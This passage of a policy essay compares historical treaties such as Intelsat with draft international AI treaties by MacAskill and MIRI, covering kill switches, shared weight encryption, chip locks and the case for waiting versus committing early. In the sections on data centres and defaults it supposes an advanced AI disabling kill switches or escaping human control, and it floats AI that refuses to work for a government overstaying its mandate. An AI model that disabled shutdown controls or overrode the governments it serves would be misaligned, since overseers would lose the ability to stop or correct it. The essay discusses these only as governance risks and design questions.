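The American government had expected since 1964 to give up some control later, and thought this was worth accepting in return for early control. It wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union, and it wanted to act before the telephone company AT&T built a network that would mostly serve rich countries. Early control also meant it could choose satellites that stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Forethought found that American negotiators expected to make promises about the permanent terms in return for this control,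 and that they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

European governments could demand such promises because they bargained together. In 1964, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that Comsat preferred to negotiate with each country separately, but might have realised that this was impossible. The British and French governments considered the political stakes of European unity "enormous".

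This explains why the United States made the promise, but not why it kept its word when a deadlock would have left it in charge. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, Seavey (1985) asked Washburn, who had led the American delegation from the end of 1969. Washburn said that Comsat's managers recognised that change was inevitable as Intelsat grew from fewer than 20 founding members to 79. He added that other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than American use, so an American voting share based on use would have fallen anyway.

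The United States also needed its partners' cooperation. A global network needed ground stations around the world, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every country one vote. According to Gleason, an American official who described Intelsat's origins in 1997, the organisation also spread the financial risk among telephone operators.

Finally, the new terms limited the American loss. Comsat kept managing the system under contract for six years, and Intelsat then had to contract out as much of its technical work as practicable. The United States also had power outside the treaty, because Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979. US State Department correspondence shows that the department's assurances to European governments about launches depended partly on Intelsat's verdict on their proposed satellites. The United States could therefore give up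 votes and still keep considerable influence over whose satellites reached orbit.

Washburn was proud of the result and was recalling events more than a decade later, so he may have made the compromise sound more natural than it was. He did remember that Comsat's chairman at the time seemed to take it as a personal defeat. The case shows that a leading state can accept a planned loss of control, but this one did so after making the early decisions it cared about most.

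The permanent terms did not last either. Katkin (2005) explains in *Communication Breakdown* that private satellites and undersea cables eventually did much of Intelsat's work. By 2000, Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in the kind of orbit it used. The US Congress required its privatisation that year, and investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion. Members kept a small treaty organisation to make sure the new owners continued to serve poor countries, separating this public purpose from the organisation built to achieve it.

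### What separates the treaties that adapted?

Four conditions help to explain the different results:

| Treaty | Agreed measurement | Cheap substitute | Voting rule | Did the leading states need the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting potential | For most uses | Two-thirds can tighten existing controls | Yes, to stop production from moving abroad |
| Intelsat | Use of the satellites | Undersea cables, for some routes | Compulsory talks; interim terms continue until replaced | Yes, for ground stations and frequencies |
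| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical structure | Other weapons | No objection, or a conference vote | Yes, for inspections abroad |
| Whaling moratorium | Whale numbers, but no shared aim | For most countries | Three-quarters, with an opt-out | Little, since whaling states could leave |
| NPT | A nuclear explosion by a set date | None for nuclear deterrence | Amendment with more than 30 vetoes | Yes, to prevent proliferation, but not to keep their own weapons |

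Measurement alone is not enough to make a treaty adapt, since the two treaties that changed least, on whaling and nuclear weapons, also had measurements. Whale counts did not help members who disagreed about the purpose of counting, and the nuclear treaty changed little even though it is widely known which countries have tested weapons. Measurement helps when members already agree on what they want to reduce.

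An easy voting rule also depends on governments being willing to accept the result. Substitutes for CFCs made a stricter ozone rule less expensive, so fewer governments had reason to resist it or leave the treaty. If CFCs had been as important to national defence as nuclear weapons, powerful states would probably have refused to let a two-thirds majority ban them.

A leading state's dependence on other states may matter most when it has to give something up. The United States needed other countries to make Intelsat work, but the nuclear powers can keep their arsenals without anyone's help. The nuclear powers did need the NPT's other members to renew the treaty in 1995, but those members gave up this leverage when they made it permanent.

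These conclusions are tentative. Four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and five treaties can cover at most five of them. Several conditions also occur together in the Montreal Protocol, so we can't tell from it which one mattered most. Once the result is known, it is also easy to find a condition that fits. A fairer test would record the conditions for a large random sample of treaties before looking at what happened to them.

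The choice of cases also leaves out treaties that collapsed. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, partly because it wanted defences against new threats. Studying only treaties that lasted makes combining stability with change look easier than it is.

### Where AI differs

Ozone negotiators had a measurement that stayed valid, because a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage today as it did in 1987. Training compute is a less stable measure, since a given amount produces more capable AI as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would improve about sixfold in the 20 months it took to list the Novichok agents. An AI treaty with the same procedure could adopt a compute threshold that was already badly out of date.

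Substitutes may also be harder to find for dangerous AI systems than for refrigerants. A hospital might manage with a narrow diagnostic system instead of a more general and dangerous one, but a government that wants superintelligence for a military advantage has no such alternative. In this respect, AI may be closer to nuclear weapons.

Military use could also keep countries from joining. Chayes reported that Sweden and Austria ruled out participating in a satellite system that reserved half its capacity for American military needs. Armed forces eventually built their own satellites, which left Intelsat mostly commercial. The same AI model might serve both a company and an army, so military and commercial uses would be harder to separate.

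The United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, notably for advanced chips and the machines that make them. This gives those allies leverage, which would weaken if the United States could make the chips itself or had already stockpiled enough.

The most important difference may be whether the leader expects its lead to shrink or grow. Everyone at the Intelsat talks expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had reason to trade later influence for early control. Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project, acknowledges that a country may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead to grow. A leader in AI might well expect its lead to grow if it thinks its own systems will speed up its research.

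## What would a deliberately temporary AI treaty look like?

A treaty can set a date for its own replacement, as the first Intelsat agreement did. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill argues that any major new law or institution should contain a reauthorisation clause, a form of sunset clause, because AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

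MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most attractive where people do not yet know enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of any national or multilateral project to build AGI.

A temporary treaty could last for a set number of years or until its members have used a set amount of computation. Suppose a treaty ends once its members have used 20 times as much computation as they used in its first year. If their use stays constant, the treaty lasts 20 years. If it doubles every year, the treaty ends during the fifth year, because the first four years use 15 units (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and the fifth would use another 16. A computation limit therefore ends the treaty sooner when AI grows quickly, which is when old terms are most likely to be out of date. But it also leaves negotiators less time, and it relies on data centre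 operators to report their figures honestly.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

MacAskill applied the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), which includes a treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but wrote them down to give people something specific to criticise.

The treaty would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members could train other models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the organisation approved and inspectors could check that the models were not learning to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

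The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, though it could join later, to make it easier for China to join. He leaves China out because he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

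The United States would own 52% of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Members would vote in proportion to their ownership, except for companies, which would have no votes. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone, but major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes.

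The two-thirds rule constrains the United States less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all the other founders' votes, or those of later members, to amend the treaty. But if only voting shares count, its proportion grows as companies buy nonvoting shares. Suppose the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes, and companies buy 12 of the remaining 23 percentage points. The American 52 points would then be exactly two-thirds of the 78 that carry votes, so the United States could amend the treaty by itself.

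MacAskill's summary of his proposal includes a rule that would prevent this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others. The draft treaty leaves this rule out, and a real treaty would need to include it.

Under the draft, the treaty is interim, and members will make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline, who must call a conference, or what majority must approve the new terms. If the new terms count as an amendment, the United States can block them, because a two-thirds majority is impossible without its vote. Enforcement is also a major decision, so the United States could veto action against itself.

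MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he doubts it would join otherwise. One of his arguments to American leaders is that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". That may be a realistic way to get a treaty signed, but it gives the United States a reason to prefer the interim terms to whatever would replace them.

### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each would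 have a veto.

Officials could change the technical limits fairly easily. A technical body would propose new thresholds, which either country could veto. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The agreement would probably need this flexibility. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. After three years at that rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 27, to less than one chip, to give the same assurance. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

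Changing the articles themselves would require the consent of every Council member, and other countries could only make recommendations. All parties would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working.

The restrictions are meant to be temporary, but the agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The article on duration includes none of them, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even if every condition were met.

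A country could leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. The terms might deter a small country from leaving, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China surrender its chips.

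| | MacAskill's draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Build AGI in one shared project | Halt progress towards superintelligence |
| Amending the treaty | Two-thirds of votes | Consent of every Council member |
| Duration | New terms due within five years of AGI, or in 2045 | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Leaving | No procedure | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
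| If members cannot agree on what comes next | No stated outcome | Restrictions continue |

If talks failed under MacAskill's draft, the project would probably continue under American control, whereas under the MIRI draft nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence. For anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, the ban is the safer arrangement to be stuck with. Someone who doubts that danger would worry about losing decades of medical and economic progress because two governments could not agree.

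The MIRI draft also gives its leading members less new power during the interim, because it bars them from building the systems that would provide it. But the United States and China would still control everyone else's access to advanced AI, and the rest of the world might face a Council that refuses to give up its power.

### What governments are discussing

Both drafts are far more detailed than anything governments have agreed. On 9 November 2026 President Macron announced a joint text in which developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies took part, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué included no timetable or penalties. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two presidents have agreed that humans should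 be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing and independent audits. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as preparation for a larger dialogue in May 2027.

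Other proposals focus on the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that inspectors and independent auditors can verify. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust.

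Verification would help either draft treaty while it was in force. If an auditor caught a country training a prohibited model, others could respond before the model was finished. But an audit would not stop a country from gaining power legally under the interim terms and then declining to give it up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model that needs fewer new institutions. Companies would develop AGI under their home country's laws, and investors and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Governments would not need to negotiate a replacement treaty, but foreign shareholders would have to rely on the host government to respect their rights.

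An episode in June 2026 suggests how much power a host government has. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department needed only a letter to require Anthropic to get a licence before providing two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. The public regained access to one of them, Fable 5, 18 days later.

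### Why the interim holder might refuse

Whether a leading country gives up power depends on what it would lose by refusing. Suppose a shared AGI project is worth 100 a year, and new terms would give the United States 40 of this. When the treaty begins, the project would be worth only 30 without the chips and equipment that the United States' partners supply. If the United States refused to renegotiate and its partners left, it would get 30 instead of 40, so it has good reason to negotiate.

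Now suppose that AGI helps the United States build its own chip industry. The project would then be worth 80 without the partners, so refusing the new terms becomes twice as valuable as accepting them. The partners have lost their leverage, even though the treaty and its deadline haven't changed.

MacAskill's timetable makes this problem worse. Talks could conclude up to five years after AGI, when the leader might be much stronger than it was at signing. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, as Forethought thinks possible, those five years would contain about 50 years of progress.

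### Shared control of data centres

MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

In the example, suppose the United States expects its partners to use the switches successfully with probability *p*. Refusing is then worth 80 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 40 only if *p* is above 50%. The partners might hesitate, because shutting down the project would also end whatever they still receive from it. American troops could guard the data centres on American soil, and an advanced AI system might find a way to disable the switches. So *p* could be high when the treaty is signed but fall below 50% by the deadline.

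The number of founders who must agree to use the switches matters too. If any of the nine could shut everything down alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the project would have about a 9% chance of an accidental shutdown each year. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto the only safeguard aimed at it. Requiring agreement from five of the other eight founders would avoid both problems, though the United States could try to block a shutdown by winning over four of them.

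### Shared control of model weights

Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would encrypt its models' weights and distribute parts of them among the nine founders. Nobody could decrypt a model unless six founders agreed, so the United States could not simply take the stored files and run them, even if they were on its territory.

But a model has to run somewhere to be useful, and the host country could seize a working copy unless special hardware keeps the weights secret during use. The host could also train a new model with the computing power on its territory and the engineers who built the first one. MacAskill recommends this safeguard only "if technically feasible". Even if it is feasible, the safeguard protects only one model, and the host could still use the knowledge, factories or weapons that the model has already helped to create.

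Scher and colleagues mention a related idea that might be stronger, although they leave it out of their draft. New AI chips could contain locks that shut them down without regular approval from several countries. A kill switch requires the partners to take a drastic step, whereas these chips would stop if the partners did nothing, much as a law with an end date expires unless it is renewed. The locks would constrain a leader only until it learned to remove them or make its own chips.

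### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline is useful only if everyone can tell when it has arrived. Under MacAskill's draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI exists. His definition is demanding because the AI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If the treaty had been in force when OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, and the committee had agreed, new terms would be due by September 2031. If the committee had disagreed, members might have to wait until 2045 for new terms. A leader that preferred the interim terms would have a strong reason to influence the committee.

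Several earlier deadlines would be harder to manipulate. Members could renegotiate every two years from the day the treaty began, while the leader still needed them. They would know less about AGI in the early rounds, but they could agree on how to share power before settling the technical rules.

The treaty should also state what happens if talks on a replacement fail. If the old terms continue, as they did with Intelsat, the country leading in AI can wait rather than negotiate. If the treaty instead expires under an ordinary sunset clause, that country might benefit even more, because it would keep the data centres on its territory and no longer have to obey the treaty's limits.

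Suspending new training until members agree would put more pressure on the leader, but it would also let a small group of members stall the talks and demand concessions. If voting shares instead changed by a formula agreed in advance, no member could gain by stalling. For example, the American share could fall to 40% at the deadline unless members chose something else. The United States would be less likely to sign a treaty with this rule.

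All these defaults are promises, and a country with overwhelming military power could break them. Programming the AI to respect the deadline might work better. Forethought suggests constraining the AI's values so that it isn't loyal to any single country or person. If the AI also refused to work for a government that had overstayed its mandate, making the AI more capable would strengthen the safeguard rather than weaken it. This would require reliable alignment and a way to stop the leader from retraining the model. Members would also have to be careful about what they asked the AI to protect, because the same methods could make a treaty permanent.

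## When is it better to wait, and when to commit early?

Even a temporary treaty commits its members to something before they know much about AGI. Some people would rather make no new rules until they know more. Others reply that waiting also has lasting effects, and that a few agreements will be impossible to make later.

### The case for waiting

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Its evidence includes the compliance industries that grow up around a statute and the way one state's mistake can spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants ended up almost everywhere before people understood the health risks. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) adds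 that legislators protect their own reputations by defending the laws they passed.

Careful drafting may not make an early law easy to apply to later technology. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts still struggle to apply it to works that people make with AI. A law can also require information that nobody uses well. Dickinson and Frazier estimate that the average environmental impact statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million. They quote government auditors who found little information on what the process achieves.

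Existing law would still cover many of AI's harms while legislators wait. If a company keeps publishing a chatbot's false statements about someone after learning that they are false, the victim can sue for defamation. If an autonomous machine injures someone, courts can ask whether its design was defective or its operator careless. Dickinson and Frazier prefer this common law, which judges develop case by case, because a judge only has to decide what was reasonable in one dispute rather than predict the next five years. Lawsuits also bring out facts about failures that no legislator could have foreseen.

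They accept that some risks may be new enough to need a statute, which should be narrow and temporary. But they doubt that American legislators will write many laws like that, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

This argument is good for most everyday harms but weaker for catastrophes. Courts usually act after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, its victims could recover about 1% of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Judge-made law can also become hard to change, as it did with Section 230. The National Law Review essay itself cites evidence against relying on lawsuits, a study in which a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants.

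### Why having no rules is also a regime

A government's decision not to regulate AI is also a policy, and it gives some groups a stake in keeping it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, points out that American deregulation came with active support for AI companies. For example, fossil fuel companies and technology lobbyists jointly backed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, arguing that American innovation depended on it. Investors who build power stations for data centres then have a reason to oppose any rule that would slow the growth of AI.

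Companies may also change their position on regulation once they have more to lose. The institute notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. Callander's argument about political power applies here, since legislators who wait may understand AI better but find the industry harder to regulate.

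Governments can also pass laws that entrench the absence of rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The moratorium would have made states wait until 2035, even those that had learned enough to act. Ending it early would have required another act of Congress, which many actors could block. Without a moratorium, any state legislature can pass a law, see what happens and amend it. Banning rules can therefore be as premature as making them, because in both cases lawmakers assume they already know what the next ten years will require.

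### Federal attempts to override state laws

Republicans in Congress tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with federal policy.

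The next proposals offered something in return for limiting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and placed federal duties on the leading developers. That June the White House also offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

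The FRONTIER Act, also from July, is narrower. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains that it would override state duties on developers only in the areas it regulates. States could no longer experiment there, but a federal rule would replace theirs, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state rules with nothing. Under the November rewrite by Representative Lori Trahan, the Act's Democratic co-author, states could correct a federal rule that was too weak, but not one that was too strict.

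None of these attempts had produced a statute by December 2026, so American law does not entrench the absence of AI rules. Political pressure has still had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a frontier AI bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia that passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there to oppose it. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill, so the letter may have delayed Utah's law by only a year.

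### The Carolina Principles

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) is a mild international version of the case for waiting. It asks governments to apply existing rules for each industry "where appropriate", to write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle, and to update rules when evidence shows that they no longer fit the technology. The published text does not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that it does.

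That leaves governments a lot of discretion, because they can disagree about which problems are new. According to IANS (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios cited commercial drones as a technology that needed new rules because aviation law was not designed for large-scale deliveries. Someone worried about loss of control could make the same argument about AI agents.

The principles are less balanced on delay. Under them, governments should consider what people lose by adopting a technology late, but no principle covers what people lose when protection arrives late. The principles are not binding, so they entrench little by themselves, but they might matter more if officials came to treat them as the normal way to regulate.

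### Agreements that depend on not knowing who will win

The case for waiting assumes that people can make the same decision later with better information, but some agreements become impossible once that information arrives. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) applies this point to rival powers such as the United States and China.

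Suppose two powers compete for 100 units of future resources. Each has an even chance of getting everything, and the loser gets nothing. Both are risk-averse, meaning that they would accept less than the average result of a gamble in return for certainty. To put a number on this, let each power value resources at their square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 to it and 25 units are worth 5. The value of the gamble is then:

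0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

Each power would value a guaranteed 25 units as much as the gamble, so it would prefer any larger guaranteed share. An even split would give each of them 50.

There is less to bargain over as the winner becomes clearer:

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
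| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Moorhouse's example has higher stakes and stronger risk aversion. The winner gets 10,000 units, the loser keeps 1, and each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds. Both would accept an even split unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92%.

He also shows that waiting reduces the expected gains whatever the current odds. Suppose the stronger power in the table has a 70% chance, and next year this is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The gains left to bargain over would then average 34, compared with 42 today. The stronger power may have reason to wait for a better offer, but the other side can give it a larger share for settling early and still do better than by waiting.

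The argument holds only if both powers agree on the odds. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64 units, for a total of 128. Governments in a race may well be this optimistic. There would also be no deal if a government would rather risk everything than share the future with a political system it hates.

A deal would also be hard to enforce, because the power that pulled ahead would gain by breaking its promise. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that no single breach would be decisive. They could also build a joint force run by AI systems that enforce the terms. Or their first deal could cover only the resources each side could use within about 20 years. This would limit the damage from a bad deal, but both sides might race to be stronger by the time they renegotiate. Moorhouse is unsure whether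 any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

### Limiting what an early deal can decide

People might also sign away a great deal before they understand its value. Moorhouse gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

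This worry applies especially to private deals, which Moorhouse would also allow. For instance, a cautious person might promise away part of a possible future fortune in return for a guaranteed minimum. He suggests requiring people to show they understand a deal before making it. Courts or trusted AI systems could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Society could also cap the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. He thinks none of these safeguards is foolproof and that they would block some good deals.

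A cap costs less than one might expect. Suppose each of the two powers promises only that, if it wins, it will give the loser 10 of the 100 units. The gamble is now worth:

0.5 × √90 + 0.5 × √10 ≈ 6.3

To a risk-averse power, a promise that the winner will give the loser 10 units is worth as much as a guaranteed 40 units, compared with 25 for no deal and 50 for an even split. The small promise therefore provides 60% of the benefit of an even split, because such a power most wants to avoid ending up with nothing. The winner would also have less reason to break it, since keeping it means giving up 10 units instead of 50.

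Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a summary of the paper, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested going further. If a deal can let wiser people cancel it later, he reasoned, it might as well let them decide most of its terms. The parties would agree now on general principles of exchange and trust their successors to apply them fairly. He doubted that anyone understands the possibilities well enough to design the terms today, and guessed that wise deals would look quite different from Moorhouse's.

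His suggestion protects against fixing the wrong terms, but it could lose the main benefit of an early deal, which is that the parties agree before they know who will win. By the time someone interprets the principles, everyone may know who won. If the text promised only a "fair share", the winner could claim 1% was fair. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing on a minimum share and an impartial interpreter at the start, and leaving the rest open.

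Other commenters proposed different agreements between the powers. OscarD feared that dividing the future into two camps would lead to threats and war, and wanted the United States and China to build one superintelligence together that gave weight to both sides' values. That would remove the rivalry but put everything under one system, making a mistake in its values harder to notice and correct. Michael Dickens replied that governments able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. His proposal is compatible with a later sharing deal, and a halt that both sides could verify might leave more time to negotiate one, because neither would be pulling ahead.

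### How to decide whether to wait

Uncertainty about how a technology works is a reason to delay detailed rules, but it can make sense to agree early on how to share power, while no one knows who will hold it. Three questions help to sort decisions into those that should wait and those to make early. The earlier example of a rule with a 60% chance of being right can illustrate them. The rule is worth 100 if it is right and 20 if it is wrong, and having no rule is worth 0.

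**How reversible is the harm from inaction?** Suppose lawmakers who wait will learn exactly which rule fits, so that waiting is worth 100 minus the harm that occurs in the meantime. The unchangeable rule is worth 68 today, so waiting is better if the harm is below 32. The revisable rule is worth 96, so waiting is better only if the harm is below 4. The case for delay is therefore strongest for rules that are hard to revise, and Dickinson and Frazier's position depends heavily on their doubt that legislators will write revisable ones. If the harm from inaction could be irreversible, as with AI that escapes human control, no later rule can make up for it.

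**How fast is knowledge growing?** If waiting raises the chance of choosing the right permanent rule only from 60% to 80%, the rule will be worth 84, and waiting makes sense only if the harm is below 16. Also, nobody will collect some evidence unless a rule requires it. If legislators postpone incident reporting until they understand AI incidents better, they may wait a long time for evidence that the reports would have provided.

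**Will the chance to agree pass?** If there is a 30% chance that legislators will be unable to pass any rule later, waiting is worth only 70 before counting the harm, which is only slightly more than the unchangeable rule. Politicians often say that time is running out. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," Representative Scott Peters said in support of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Keith reports that none of the three speakers at the December panel on state AI laws predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Congress will be able to try again in 2027, however. A shift in bargaining power is better evidence than such warnings that a chance will pass, because a country that has pulled ahead has little reason to accept terms it would have welcomed when the two sides were evenly matched.

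| Decision | Harm from waiting | What people would learn by waiting | Will the chance pass? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compute threshold | Mostly correctable | Whether compute still tracks danger | Probably not | Use a provisional number |
| Incident reporting | Lost evidence | Little, without reports | Probably not | Start now |
| Limits on AI that might escape control | Possibly irreversible | Whether safety methods work | Perhaps | Act now and review often |
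| Minimum shares for rival powers | Possibly irreversible | Who is winning, which ends the bargain | Yes | Agree early on a small share |
| Detailed rights for AI systems | Unclear | Possibly a great deal | Partly | Agree on principles and leave details open |

Limits on dangerous AI are the hardest case in the table, because the possible harm is irreversible while knowledge about the systems is growing quickly. Acting early on a guess may block useful technology for years, but waiting for proof might mean acting only after a disaster has happened. The choice depends on how likely one thinks such a disaster is, and experts disagree widely about that.
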